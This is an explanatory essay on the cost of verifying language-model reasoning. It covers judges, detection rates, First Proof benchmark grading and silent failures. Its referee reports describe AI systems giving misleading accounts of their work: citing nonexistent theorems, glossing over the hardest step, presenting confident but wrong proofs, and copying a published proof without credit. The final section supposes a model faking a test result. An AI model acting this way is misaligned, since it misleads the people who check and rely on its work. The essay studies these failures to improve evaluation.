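# Verification cost and silent failure in evaluating language model reasoning

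## Reasoning without an answer key

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to write more text. The stronger models now write long pieces of reasoning, such as proofs, ethical arguments, and conclusions from a set of experiments. Evaluation means finding out how good this reasoning is. Developers use the results to choose what to train and release, and anyone who wants to act on a model's conclusion also needs to know whether the reasoning behind it is good. Checking school arithmetic takes seconds, but checking a new proof can take specialists days, and nobody has a procedure for settling whether an argument in moral philosophy is right.

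### Keys, judges and rubrics

The easiest way to score reasoning is with an answer key, a trusted record of the correct answers. A model works through 500 problems, a short script compares each final answer with the key, and the share of matches is the score. This works only if someone has already found the correct answers and they come in a form a script can match, such as a number or a choice among four options. The script also checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it, so a model gets full marks even if it guessed correctly or made two errors that cancelled out.

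Where no answer key exists, or where the reasoning itself matters, a person or another model judges the output. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a two-part series on measuring AI capabilities, treats careful human grading as a gold standard for work that is hard to mark automatically, for example by asking the maintainers of a software project whether they would accept a change that an AI system wrote. Human judging assumes that the judge can tell good work from bad, has the time to do so, and would reach much the same verdict as another competent judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the last assumption explicit in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where they treat the human verdict as the truth and assume that any disagreement among humans is absent or already resolved.

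Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In preference evaluation, the judge compares outputs from several models and picks the best one, and the score is a win rate. In the other method, the judge grades each output separately, and the score is the share it accepts. A win rate only ranks the models, since the winning output may also be wrong. With either method, people still have to label a sample by hand to estimate how often the judge errs.

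A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a human or model judge marks an output. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for critiques of philosophical texts, with separate entries for how central the attacked point is and how much of the critique is irrelevant. Rubrics help judges mark consistently and let outsiders see what a score meant. However, a rubric depends on its writer knowing what good work in the field consists of. It also leaves the hard part of judging to be done, because applying a criterion such as "every step follows from the one before" is no easier than checking the proof without a rubric.

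### Conceptual questions

Each of these methods depends at some point on a person who can recognise a right answer. Cooper and colleagues were interested in what they call conceptual questions, where nobody has realistic access to a true answer and there is no widely accepted method for reaching one, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

Take "what is 17 × 24?" The answer is 408, a key can hold it, and anyone who distrusts the key can multiply again.

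A research-level proof has no answer key, because nobody knows whether a proof exists until somebody finds one. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, was still open when Cooper and colleagues listed it in September 2025 as a typical *non*-conceptual question. They could classify it that way because mathematicians agreed on what would settle it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved it with a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

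A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a machine can check, and was too long for any referee to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within about a day, using an agreed method in place of an answer key. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the vetted statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

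Utilitarianism holds, roughly, that the right act is the one that brings about the most good overall. No calculation or experiment exists that both its supporters and its critics would accept as settling whether it is the best moral theory, but they can still agree on whether a particular argument about it is relevant. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone objecting that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of value. If its defender has explicitly confined the theory to finite cases, a utilitarian and an anti-utilitarian can agree that the objection is nearly irrelevant, even if they agree on nothing else.

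A question can be hard to answer and still have an accepted method. Establishing whether a chemical causes cancer may take decades, but toxicologists have recognised methods for doing it, so the question is empirical. Many real problems combine a question of this kind with a conceptual one. For a voting system, whether a given set of requirements contradicts itself is a mathematical question, but which requirements the system ought to meet is conceptual. A model can get the mathematics right and the conceptual part badly wrong in the same essay, so marks for the mathematics are no evidence about the conceptual part.

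The lack of an answer key hampers training as well as scoring. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train current models with plentiful data and reliable feedback on performance, so models are typically worse where nobody can verify the work. Mistakes should therefore be more common where evaluation is weakest.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

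Conceptual questions lie towards the fuzzy end of a scale that runs from crisp to fuzzy. The terms go back to a November 2024 post by Leike in the newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts the scale and defines its ends. A crisp task has clear criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on what counts as correct. The paper's examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they do when asked what a research paper implies.

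*Benchmarking Real Work* uses "fuzzy" a little differently from Bowkis and colleagues. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, which can happen because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. A 100-page proof in ordinary prose is fairly fuzzy by this definition, but it is crisp for Bowkis and colleagues because experts who put in the work would agree on whether it is correct. A task that is crisp in their sense can therefore still be hard to check.

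Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the label "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is *systematically* flawed, and they worry that AI safety research contains many of these. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A panel of the best physicists in 1880 would have agreed on the wrong answer, and adding more judges would not have corrected it.

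Some tasks that look clear-cut also depend on judgement. In red teaming, where testers try to make an AI system misbehave, the misbehaviour either occurs or doesn't, but someone has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the transcript. Formal proof involves judgement too. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates the claim an author makes in a paper, the artefact a computer runs, and the resulting verdict. A proof assistant such as Lean is reliable on the step from artefact to verdict, but no tool covers the step from claim to artefact.

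That step can fail on a large scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and around 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. According to a passage of that post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, 290 results have code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who looks no further than "checked in Lean" will think the check covered more than it did.

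### The two errors of a check

A check, in the broadest sense, is any procedure that passes some outputs and rejects others, whether it is a script with an answer key or a professor with a red pen. It can go wrong by passing unsound work or by rejecting sound work. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 40 are sound, and a model judge marks them all:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
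|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Unsound proofs | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The detection rate, *d*, is the share of unsound outputs that the check catches, here 42 out of 60, or 0.7. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound outputs that the check wrongly rejects, here 4 out of 40, or 0.1. Names for these quantities vary in the literature. Lee and colleagues call *d* specificity and 1 − *f* sensitivity.

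The chance that a passed proof is unsound depends on how many of the proofs were sound to begin with, as well as on the judge's two rates. In the table, 18 of the 54 passed proofs are unsound, or one in three. If 90 of the 100 proofs had been sound, a judge with the same rates would have passed 84, of which only 3 would have been unsound. Evaluators therefore need to know how good the work is to decide how far to trust a pass, but that is usually what they are trying to find out.

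Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are both 1 for a judge that rejects everything and both 0 for one that passes everything. The right balance depends on how the judge's verdicts are used. If experts will read whatever passes, they lose some hours on an unsound proof, but a sound proof that the judge rejected may be lost for good. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore aims for the highest possible detection rate while keeping false alarms low. If nobody will check the work again before acting on its conclusion, passing unsound work is usually the worse mistake.

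### What a score inherits from its check

The judge in the table would report a score of 54% for a model that is right 40% of the time. If *s* is the share of outputs that are sound, the share that passes is, on average,

*s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*).

With *d* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so the same judge overestimates weak models and underestimates strong ones. Lee and colleagues put the crossover at 75% for a judge with these rates. An evaluator who knows *d* and *f* can correct the observed score by subtracting 1 − *d* and dividing the result by *d* − *f*. For the table, that gives (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.4, which is the model's true accuracy. When *d* equals *f*, the correction is impossible because the judge passes sound and unsound work equally often, and its score carries no information about the model's accuracy.

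*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that testing on more problems reduces random variation but not a judge's systematic distortion. With ten thousand proofs, the 54% would be a very precise estimate, but it would still contain that distortion.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. A second model might also be right 40% of the time but make errors that read more smoothly, so that the judge catches only half of them. It would score 66%. A third model, right 60% of the time and with errors as easy to catch as the first model's, would also score 66%. The scores therefore can't distinguish a model that is right more often from one whose errors are harder to catch, but having people label a sample from each model separately can.

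That remedy assumes that people can label outputs by sorting them into the two rows of the table. This is easy for arithmetic and laborious for proofs. But nobody can say which row the claim that utilitarianism is the best moral theory belongs in, so a judge's detection rate on such conclusions can't be measured for now.

The volume of reasoning to check has grown because reasoning has become much easier to produce. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, which unintentionally kept a good deal of unreliable work out of scientific publishing. AI has made plausible papers easier to write without making them comparably easier to check. The mathematician Terence Tao makes a similar observation about ideas in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation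 cost to near zero*, and sees verification as the new bottleneck.

Ma doubts that better AI will be enough to check what AI produces, partly because anyone can keep flooding journals with the output of weaker systems, and partly because a checker has to work through each paper separately. The Riemann proof is a fair counterexample, because certifying its 17 million lines took about a day, but this depended on a formal language and a statement that experts had vetted in advance. Ma notes that science outside mathematics has no equivalent of formal proof.

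Even in mathematics, papers are produced faster than they are verified. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 722 papers came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half were unverified on the day of release. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Reviewers in that position can often read only a fraction of the work, and Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate in *More Claims, Less Evidence* that a passed spot check becomes weaker evidence as the work grows and the amount of checking stays the same.

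## What it costs to check a piece of reasoning

Reviewers spot-check because reading everything would cost too much. Verification cost is the time, money and expertise needed to establish, to a stated reliability, whether an output is sound. The definition includes reliability because a check can be much quicker if it is allowed to be wrong more often. Suppose a referee charges $400 and catches 80% of unsound proofs. If one objection is enough to reject a proof, and referees miss errors independently of one another, two referees catch 96% for $800 and three catch just over 99% for $1,200. Real referees tend to overlook the same errors, so adding a second usually raises the catch rate by less than this calculation suggests.

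Verification cost is the effort needed to check a piece of reasoning. It is easy to confuse with the difficulty of producing the reasoning or the price of running the model. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a lattice theory problem that two mathematicians spent four to five months on. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, proved the result for $11 in computing charges. The verification cost was the time three specialists then spent establishing that the model's proof was right.

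### The price of one sound result

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the text of a lecture, treats expense, human supervision and success rate as part of any claim about what AI can do in mathematics. A short formula connects them. Let *g* be the cost of generating one output, *c* the cost of checking it, and *p* the share of outputs that are sound. On average it takes 1/*p* outputs to get a sound one, and someone has to pay for generating and checking the failures too. If the check never errs, one sound result costs

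(*g* + *c*) / *p*.

If a model writes a proof for $1, a specialist charges $400 to check it, and one proof in ten is sound, each sound proof costs an average of $401 / 0.1 = $4,010. Making the model free would reduce that by only $10, to $4,000. Halving the specialist's fee would reduce it to $2,010, and doubling the share of sound proofs would reduce it to $2,005.

Suppose an expert would prove the same result for $3,000. The model is cheaper only if 401 / *p* is below 3,000, so *p* must exceed about 0.13. This comparison slightly favors the expert, because experts make mistakes too. If the expert is right nine times in ten and checking each proof also costs $400, a sound proof from the expert costs $3,400 / 0.9, or about $3,780, and the model breaks even at a *p* of about 0.11.

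The formula also assumes that bad proofs take as long to check as good ones, which is often false. If the specialist can dismiss an unsound proof for $50 because the error is on the first page, the average check costs $85 instead of $400, and a sound proof costs $860 to obtain. Making errors easier to spot would therefore save far more here than making the model cheaper.

The price of a check doesn't reflect the harm done by its errors. With a detection rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, nine sound proofs and 27 unsound ones pass out of 100 proofs at *p* = 0.1. The buyer has paid $40,100, or about $4,460 for each sound proof that passed, and still doesn't know which nine of the 36 are sound.

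Of the three quantities, *p* is usually the hardest to find. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely say how many they tried, so the announcements are "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's release of October 2026 is a partial exception. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems with full or partial solutions out of 4,000 attempted, or about 9%. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000 to generate, so the cost of generation isn't always trivial.

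For a mathematician reading the release, *p* is the share of sound work among the outputs that reach the checker, not 9%, because OpenAI had already discarded most of the failures. This filtering can raise *p* a great deal, but readers can't tell by how much until they have checked a sample themselves.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Factoring 8,051 requires searching for a number that divides it, while checking the answer 83 × 97 requires only multiplication. As the numbers get longer, the search slows down far more than the multiplication does. The two factors are a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone confirm the answer without repeating the search.

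A counterexample to a general claim can also have a short certificate, but Leech and colleagues class only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results as counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, and a general proof in ordinary prose has no short certificate. The reader has to follow all of it, because one bad step can invalidate everything after it, and checking a single step may be as hard as solving the original problem.

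Checking a step in a proof can require new research, as referees found when they graded AI solutions for Abouzaid and colleagues. ChatGPT's answer to a question in probability relied on a lemma that its cited sources did not contain. The referees noticed that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was open. They could reject the solution because it gave no reason to believe the lemma, but confirming the lemma would have meant proving an open conjecture. In another solution, about structures called matroids, an AI system cited the literature for a fact that the literature does not contain. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a lot of time on how one might prove it, and agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

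Lean checks every step of a formal proof at almost no cost, so a developer can use a model that nearly always fails. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine (2.5%), at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, each solution cost about $11,800, nearly all of it for generation. Paying a specialist $400 to read each of the 353 attempts would have added about $15,700 per solution.

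Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 harder Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none. Lean checked the proofs, so no referee had to read the failed ones.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* notes that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(*δn*) for some fixed *δ* above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for *n* variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause involves at most three variables. As with the Riemann hypothesis, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

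A reader who trusts Lean can skip the details of the new algorithm but still has to check the definitions. The formal version of 3-SAT has to be the usual one, *n* has to count the variables, and the time bound has to hold for every formula, not just most of them. The definition of a computing step also matters, because a theorem about a machine that can multiply numbers of any length in one step would not refute the hypothesis, even if Lean had verified it. Checking a few definitions takes much less time than refereeing a long proof, but it still requires someone who knows the field.

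People get such statements wrong fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then audited the files and found mistakes in the translations of 11 papers. For another seven, the audits found that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. In a larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026. Writing the formal proofs has become much easier, and Axiom Math's prover had completed them for 40 of the 50 papers by then. Getting the statement right is therefore becoming a larger share of the remaining work.

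Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean file may compile with placeholders where parts of the proof should go, and a check may no longer apply if someone later edits the source. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a platform that keeps a separate record of what each check covered.

### First Proof

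Most mathematics is still written in prose, and the First Proof project shows most clearly what checking it involves. The project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but have not published, so a model can't look up the solution. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the project, describes it as a preliminary attempt at an objective and realistic test.

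In the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems, let anyone try them for a week and then released the solutions. They had no funding and did no formal grading. Participants discussed the answers on a message board, and AI systems collectively solved at least six problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. But the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", and they often couldn't tell how much a human had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says the company used human judgement to pick the best of a few attempts at some problems. Picking the best attempt is a form of checking, and the price of the solution doesn't include that work.

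Abouzaid and colleagues ran every system themselves for the second batch, from March to June 2026. Each system got the same ten problems, up to 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and have them check and revise their work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton.

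The systems produced 39 solutions, because server errors kept ProofCouncil from answering problem 6. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three of 30 expert referees. The editors read the referees' reports and gave each solution one of four grades. "Essentially flawless" meant that any complaints were about style, and "minor revisions" meant that an expert could readily correct the few errors. "Major revisions" meant that a flaw would take significant work to repair, and "reject" meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable. Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions had to choose minor if they would not need to see the corrected version. Whether a solution passed therefore depended partly on whether it would need another check by an expert.

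| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
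| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passed | 6 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus's developers reported technical faults in at least four of its calls, so it could probably have scored higher. On problem 5, ProofCouncil found a novel route and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. But on problem 2, all three systems that passed adapted a published proof of a closely related theorem, in places line by line and without proper credit.

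The problems that took people longest were not the ones the AI systems failed to solve. All four systems found a counterexample for problem 7, which the human authors had settled in a few hours. Two gave flawless proofs for problem 6, which had taken months. None of them solved problem 4, which had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested that the unsolved problems were further from anything already in the literature.

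The referees repeatedly complained that the systems tended to work through routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, often by saying that it followed from "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that did not contain the result. On problem 4, ChatGPT cited a nonexistent theorem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and the rest of the solution followed trivially from it. On problem 5, ChatGPT cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that gap, and the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake. Correct routine detail takes time to read and tells the reader very little about whether the proof works, and a reader who checks steps at random will mostly check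 routine ones.

Still, experts who spent hours checking solutions almost always agreed on which ones passed. In the individual recommendations that Jiang and colleagues tabulate, the referees were unanimous on this for 38 of the 39 solutions and split only on Moonshot's answer to problem 7. Their verdicts weren't fully independent, because they worked in the same building and could ask one another for mathematical clarification.

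The referees' agreement was expensive. Thirty of them spent two days at Harvard on what Williams, in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, called a "painful, thankless task". That is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution. Reviewing a typical proof for a journal takes half a year or more from start to finish. Abouzaid and colleagues published the computing charges but put no price on the referees' time, so the last column below assumes $800 a day, or about $1,230 per solution.

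| System | Computing cost, total | Computing cost per pass | Cost per pass with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | $23 | about $2,480 |
| ProofCouncil | $3,186 | $531 | about $2,380 |
| Moonshot | $4,799 | $960 | about $3,420 |
| Momus | $1,014 | $1,014 | about $13,320 |

A passing proof from ProofCouncil cost 23 times as much in computing as one from ChatGPT. With the referees included, the two cost about the same, because ProofCouncil wasted less of the referees' time. One more or one fewer pass would change the order, so the table can't show which system is better value, but it does show that computing cost is a poor guide to total cost. People are still likely to go by computing cost, because they are billed for it, whereas mathematicians generally referee for journals without pay.

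Language models can grade answers more cheaply than experts. Jiang and colleagues report that their system, Ansatz, later passed all ten of these problems, one with only a partial result. Language models did the grading, however, and Jiang and colleagues distinguish such verdicts from expert validation. Checking by models also takes computation, and Ansatz's verifier accounted for about 15% of the text the system processed.

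The third batch came in October 2026, with five systems and proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 experts again met for two days, this time at Carnegie Mellon University. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Jiang and colleagues give the scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more in correctness counting as a correct solution. Wrong answers could now lose points, so a system did better to submit nothing than a bad proof.

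According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil, an academic harness, got nine of ten problems right for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven right for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four. Humanize, built on a model anyone can download, spent about $2,000 and solved none. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer five problems, which left the referees five fewer solutions to read, and got three of the other five right.

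Between June and October, the computing bill fell by about 70% for OpenAI's model and about 40% for ProofCouncil, while the meeting of referees stayed the same size. First Proof raises the concern that the price of the more powerful systems may become a barrier to basic research. In computing alone, ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost $926 each. Once referees are included at the same assumed $800 a day, however, a correct solution costs roughly $1,400 from ProofCouncil and $1,500 from GPT-6 Astra. A university that already pays for its mathematicians' time might reasonably prefer ProofCouncil, despite its larger computing bill.

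### Whether the explanation helps the checker

Two correct proofs can differ greatly in how long they take to check. All three referees accepted Moonshot's proof for problem 6, but one found its technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that the proof was hard to check line by line. ChatGPT answered problem 7 correctly but didn't properly specify which of several standard methods of calculation it was using, so referees had to work that out before they could verify the answer. None of the systems drew figures for the geometry problem, where specialists rely on them. Even in the third batch, about a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

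*Error verifiability* is the degree to which a model's justification helps a rater tell whether the answer is right. To measure it, an evaluator takes questions with known answers, has raters judge the model's answers with and without the justification, and compares how accurate their judgments are. Error verifiability differs from accuracy because a model that is nearly always right can still give reasons that nobody can use to catch its rare mistakes. It also differs from persuasiveness, since a justification can make people more willing to accept every answer without helping them tell which ones are right.

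The share of answers that raters judge correctly can hide this difference. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without a justification, raters accept 60% of the right answers and reject 60% of the wrong ones, so they judge 60 of the 100 correctly. With a fluent justification, they accept 95% of the right answers but reject only 20% of the wrong ones. They now judge 80 correctly, but they catch only four of the 20 wrong answers instead of 12, and the average of the two rates falls from 60% to 57.5%. An evaluator who wants to know whether explanations help people check answers should therefore report the two rates separately or give them equal weight.

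The benefit would be largest where wrong answers take as long to check as right ones. In the earlier example, dismissing unsound proofs for $50 each instead of $400 reduced the cost of a sound one from $4,010 to $860. A model could achieve some of that saving without getting more answers right, by stating its key step plainly and indicating where it has no proof. Some systems in First Proof's second batch did this. ProofCouncil's failed attempt at problem 4 made very clear that it did not establish the main result, so the referees did not have to search for the gap. Generating the attempt still cost $951.

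### When the check is an experiment

Outside mathematics, checking whether an idea is right often requires an experiment. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and the search for computer programs, where a machine can often verify a candidate immediately, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Checking a hypothesis takes more experiments when each one is only partly informative. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, and an experiment supports 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. After one favourable result, the hypothesis has a 31% chance of being true. A second independent experiment with the same result raises this to 64%, and a third to 88%. A lab that wants to be 85% sure therefore has to run three experiments on each hypothesis that keeps getting favourable results, and three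 may not be enough if the experiments share a flaw.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, and many wanted help verifying AI output. The paper concludes that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

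AI can save a lab time and still lengthen its queue of untested ideas. A lab that thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight adds two to its backlog. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses and frees enough time to test nine, the backlog grows by 11 a month. The survey can't establish that this happened, because it records what scientists said about their own work and a backlog can grow for other reasons. A longer backlog also isn't necessarily bad if the lab can pick out the promising ideas.

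### When the checker is wrong

Checking reasoning against an answer key still has a cost, because somebody has to pay for the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite final answer. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Comparing an answer with the key takes moments because an expert did the calculation beforehand. If that day's work costs $800 and 20 models are tested, the key adds $40 per answer, more than ten times GPT-6 Astra's average cost of generating one.

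The experts had also made mistakes. Graders first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but those answers were right, and the model had found errors in the human solutions. A few such errors matter a lot when models are strong. If four of the 50 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 46. If a model is right 98% of the time and the key 92% of the time, with independent errors, the key is wrong and the model right in about four out of five cases where they disagree.

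A reference solution can mislead an AI checker in much the same way. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model judge compared AI-written proofs with human ones and flagged 29 errors. Two experts with mathematical training reviewed all 29, confirming 26 and overturning three. In all three, the statement to be proved concerned only square numbers, but the human proof also covered cubes, and the judge counted their absence from the AI proof as a gap.

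In both cases, people found the checker's mistakes by rechecking answers it had rejected. This is a sensible use of expert time, but it only uncovers sound work that the checker wrongly rejected. When a model and the answer key make the same mistake, the answer gets full marks, and there is no disagreement to prompt anyone to recheck it.

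## Errors that pass unnoticed

A silent failure is an unsound output that the check applied to it does not detect, such as an answer that gets full marks because the key contains the same mistake. The definition depends on the check because one check can miss an error that another catches easily. A non-expert would probably miss ChatGPT's confusion of "almost everywhere" with "everywhere" in First Proof's second batch, but the referees caught it and Lean would have rejected it automatically. Lean does accept OpenAI's code for Lech's conjecture, and only someone who reads the statement will see what is wrong.

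A model's approval of its own proof is weaker evidence of correctness than another model's approval. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports on more than 5,000 AI-written proofs that people had graded. The best model judged proofs correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for people, but models were significantly worse at finding errors in proofs they had written themselves.

If a check detects a fraction *d* of unsound outputs, the remaining 1 − *d* fail silently. When reviewers find no errors, the work may be excellent or the check may have a low *d*.

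### Right answers from unsound reasoning

An answer key misses many errors because it covers only the last line. Suppose the task is to simplify 16/64:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Divide top and bottom by 16 and write 1/4 | Divide top and bottom by 16, get 1/4, then tick the box for 1/5 |
| Unsound reasoning | Cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4 | Subtract 15 from top and bottom, which leaves 1/49 |

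Under the answer key, everything in the left column passes, including the crossed-out sixes. Crossing out the sixes only gives a wrong answer on another fraction, such as 36/64, which becomes 3/4 instead of 9/16. The student who ticked the wrong box gets no marks, though their method was correct.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the same four outcomes and proposes a Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score to tell them apart without an answer key. It calls a failure silent only when the answer is right and the reasoning invalid. The definition used here also covers wrong answers when nobody has a key to compare them with.

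AI solutions can often reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports human checks of the reasoning behind AI answers to 146 olympiad-style problems. The final answer was right for 117, but the reasoning was sound for only 58 of those. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right, none with sound reasoning. All 29 wrong answers came from unsound reasoning, so checking answers against a key would catch 29 of the 88 unsound solutions, a detection rate of 0.33. Newer models would probably reason better on these problems, but an answer key would still miss unsound reasoning that leads to a right answer.

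### Hallucination, admitted failure and deception

A hallucination is made-up content presented as fact in a model's output, such as a citation of a theorem that nobody has proved. An error is silent if checks don't find it, whether or not it is a hallucination. Anyone who looks up the citation will discover the made-up theorem within minutes. But a proof may omit a case without containing anything made up, and every reader may miss the omission.

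An admitted failure is not silent, because readers can see from the output that something is missing, as in ProofCouncil's attempt at First Proof's problem 4. Such admissions used to be rare. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test on research-level problems, found that models almost never declined to attempt a proof, and that when they were stuck they presented convincing but incorrect ones. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the same pattern in early results on First Proof's first ten questions, where the models produced long, well-typeset proofs that were wrong in substance. This can change, since Siege declined half of the problems in the third batch in October 2026.

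A model's stated reasons may also differ from those that produced its answer. It might reproduce a memorised answer and then write a derivation to match. If the derivation is valid, the answer is still justified. The mismatch matters more when a reader uses the stated reasons to predict what the model will recommend in the next case.

Whether a model deceived or cheated depends on how an error came about, not on whether anyone noticed it. A model that fakes a test result has cheated even if everyone notices the fake, while an honest mistake in a long calculation may go unnoticed for years. A silent failure is therefore not evidence that a model meant to mislead anyone, and a model with no tendency to deceive can still produce many of them.

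### What a reader can see in the text

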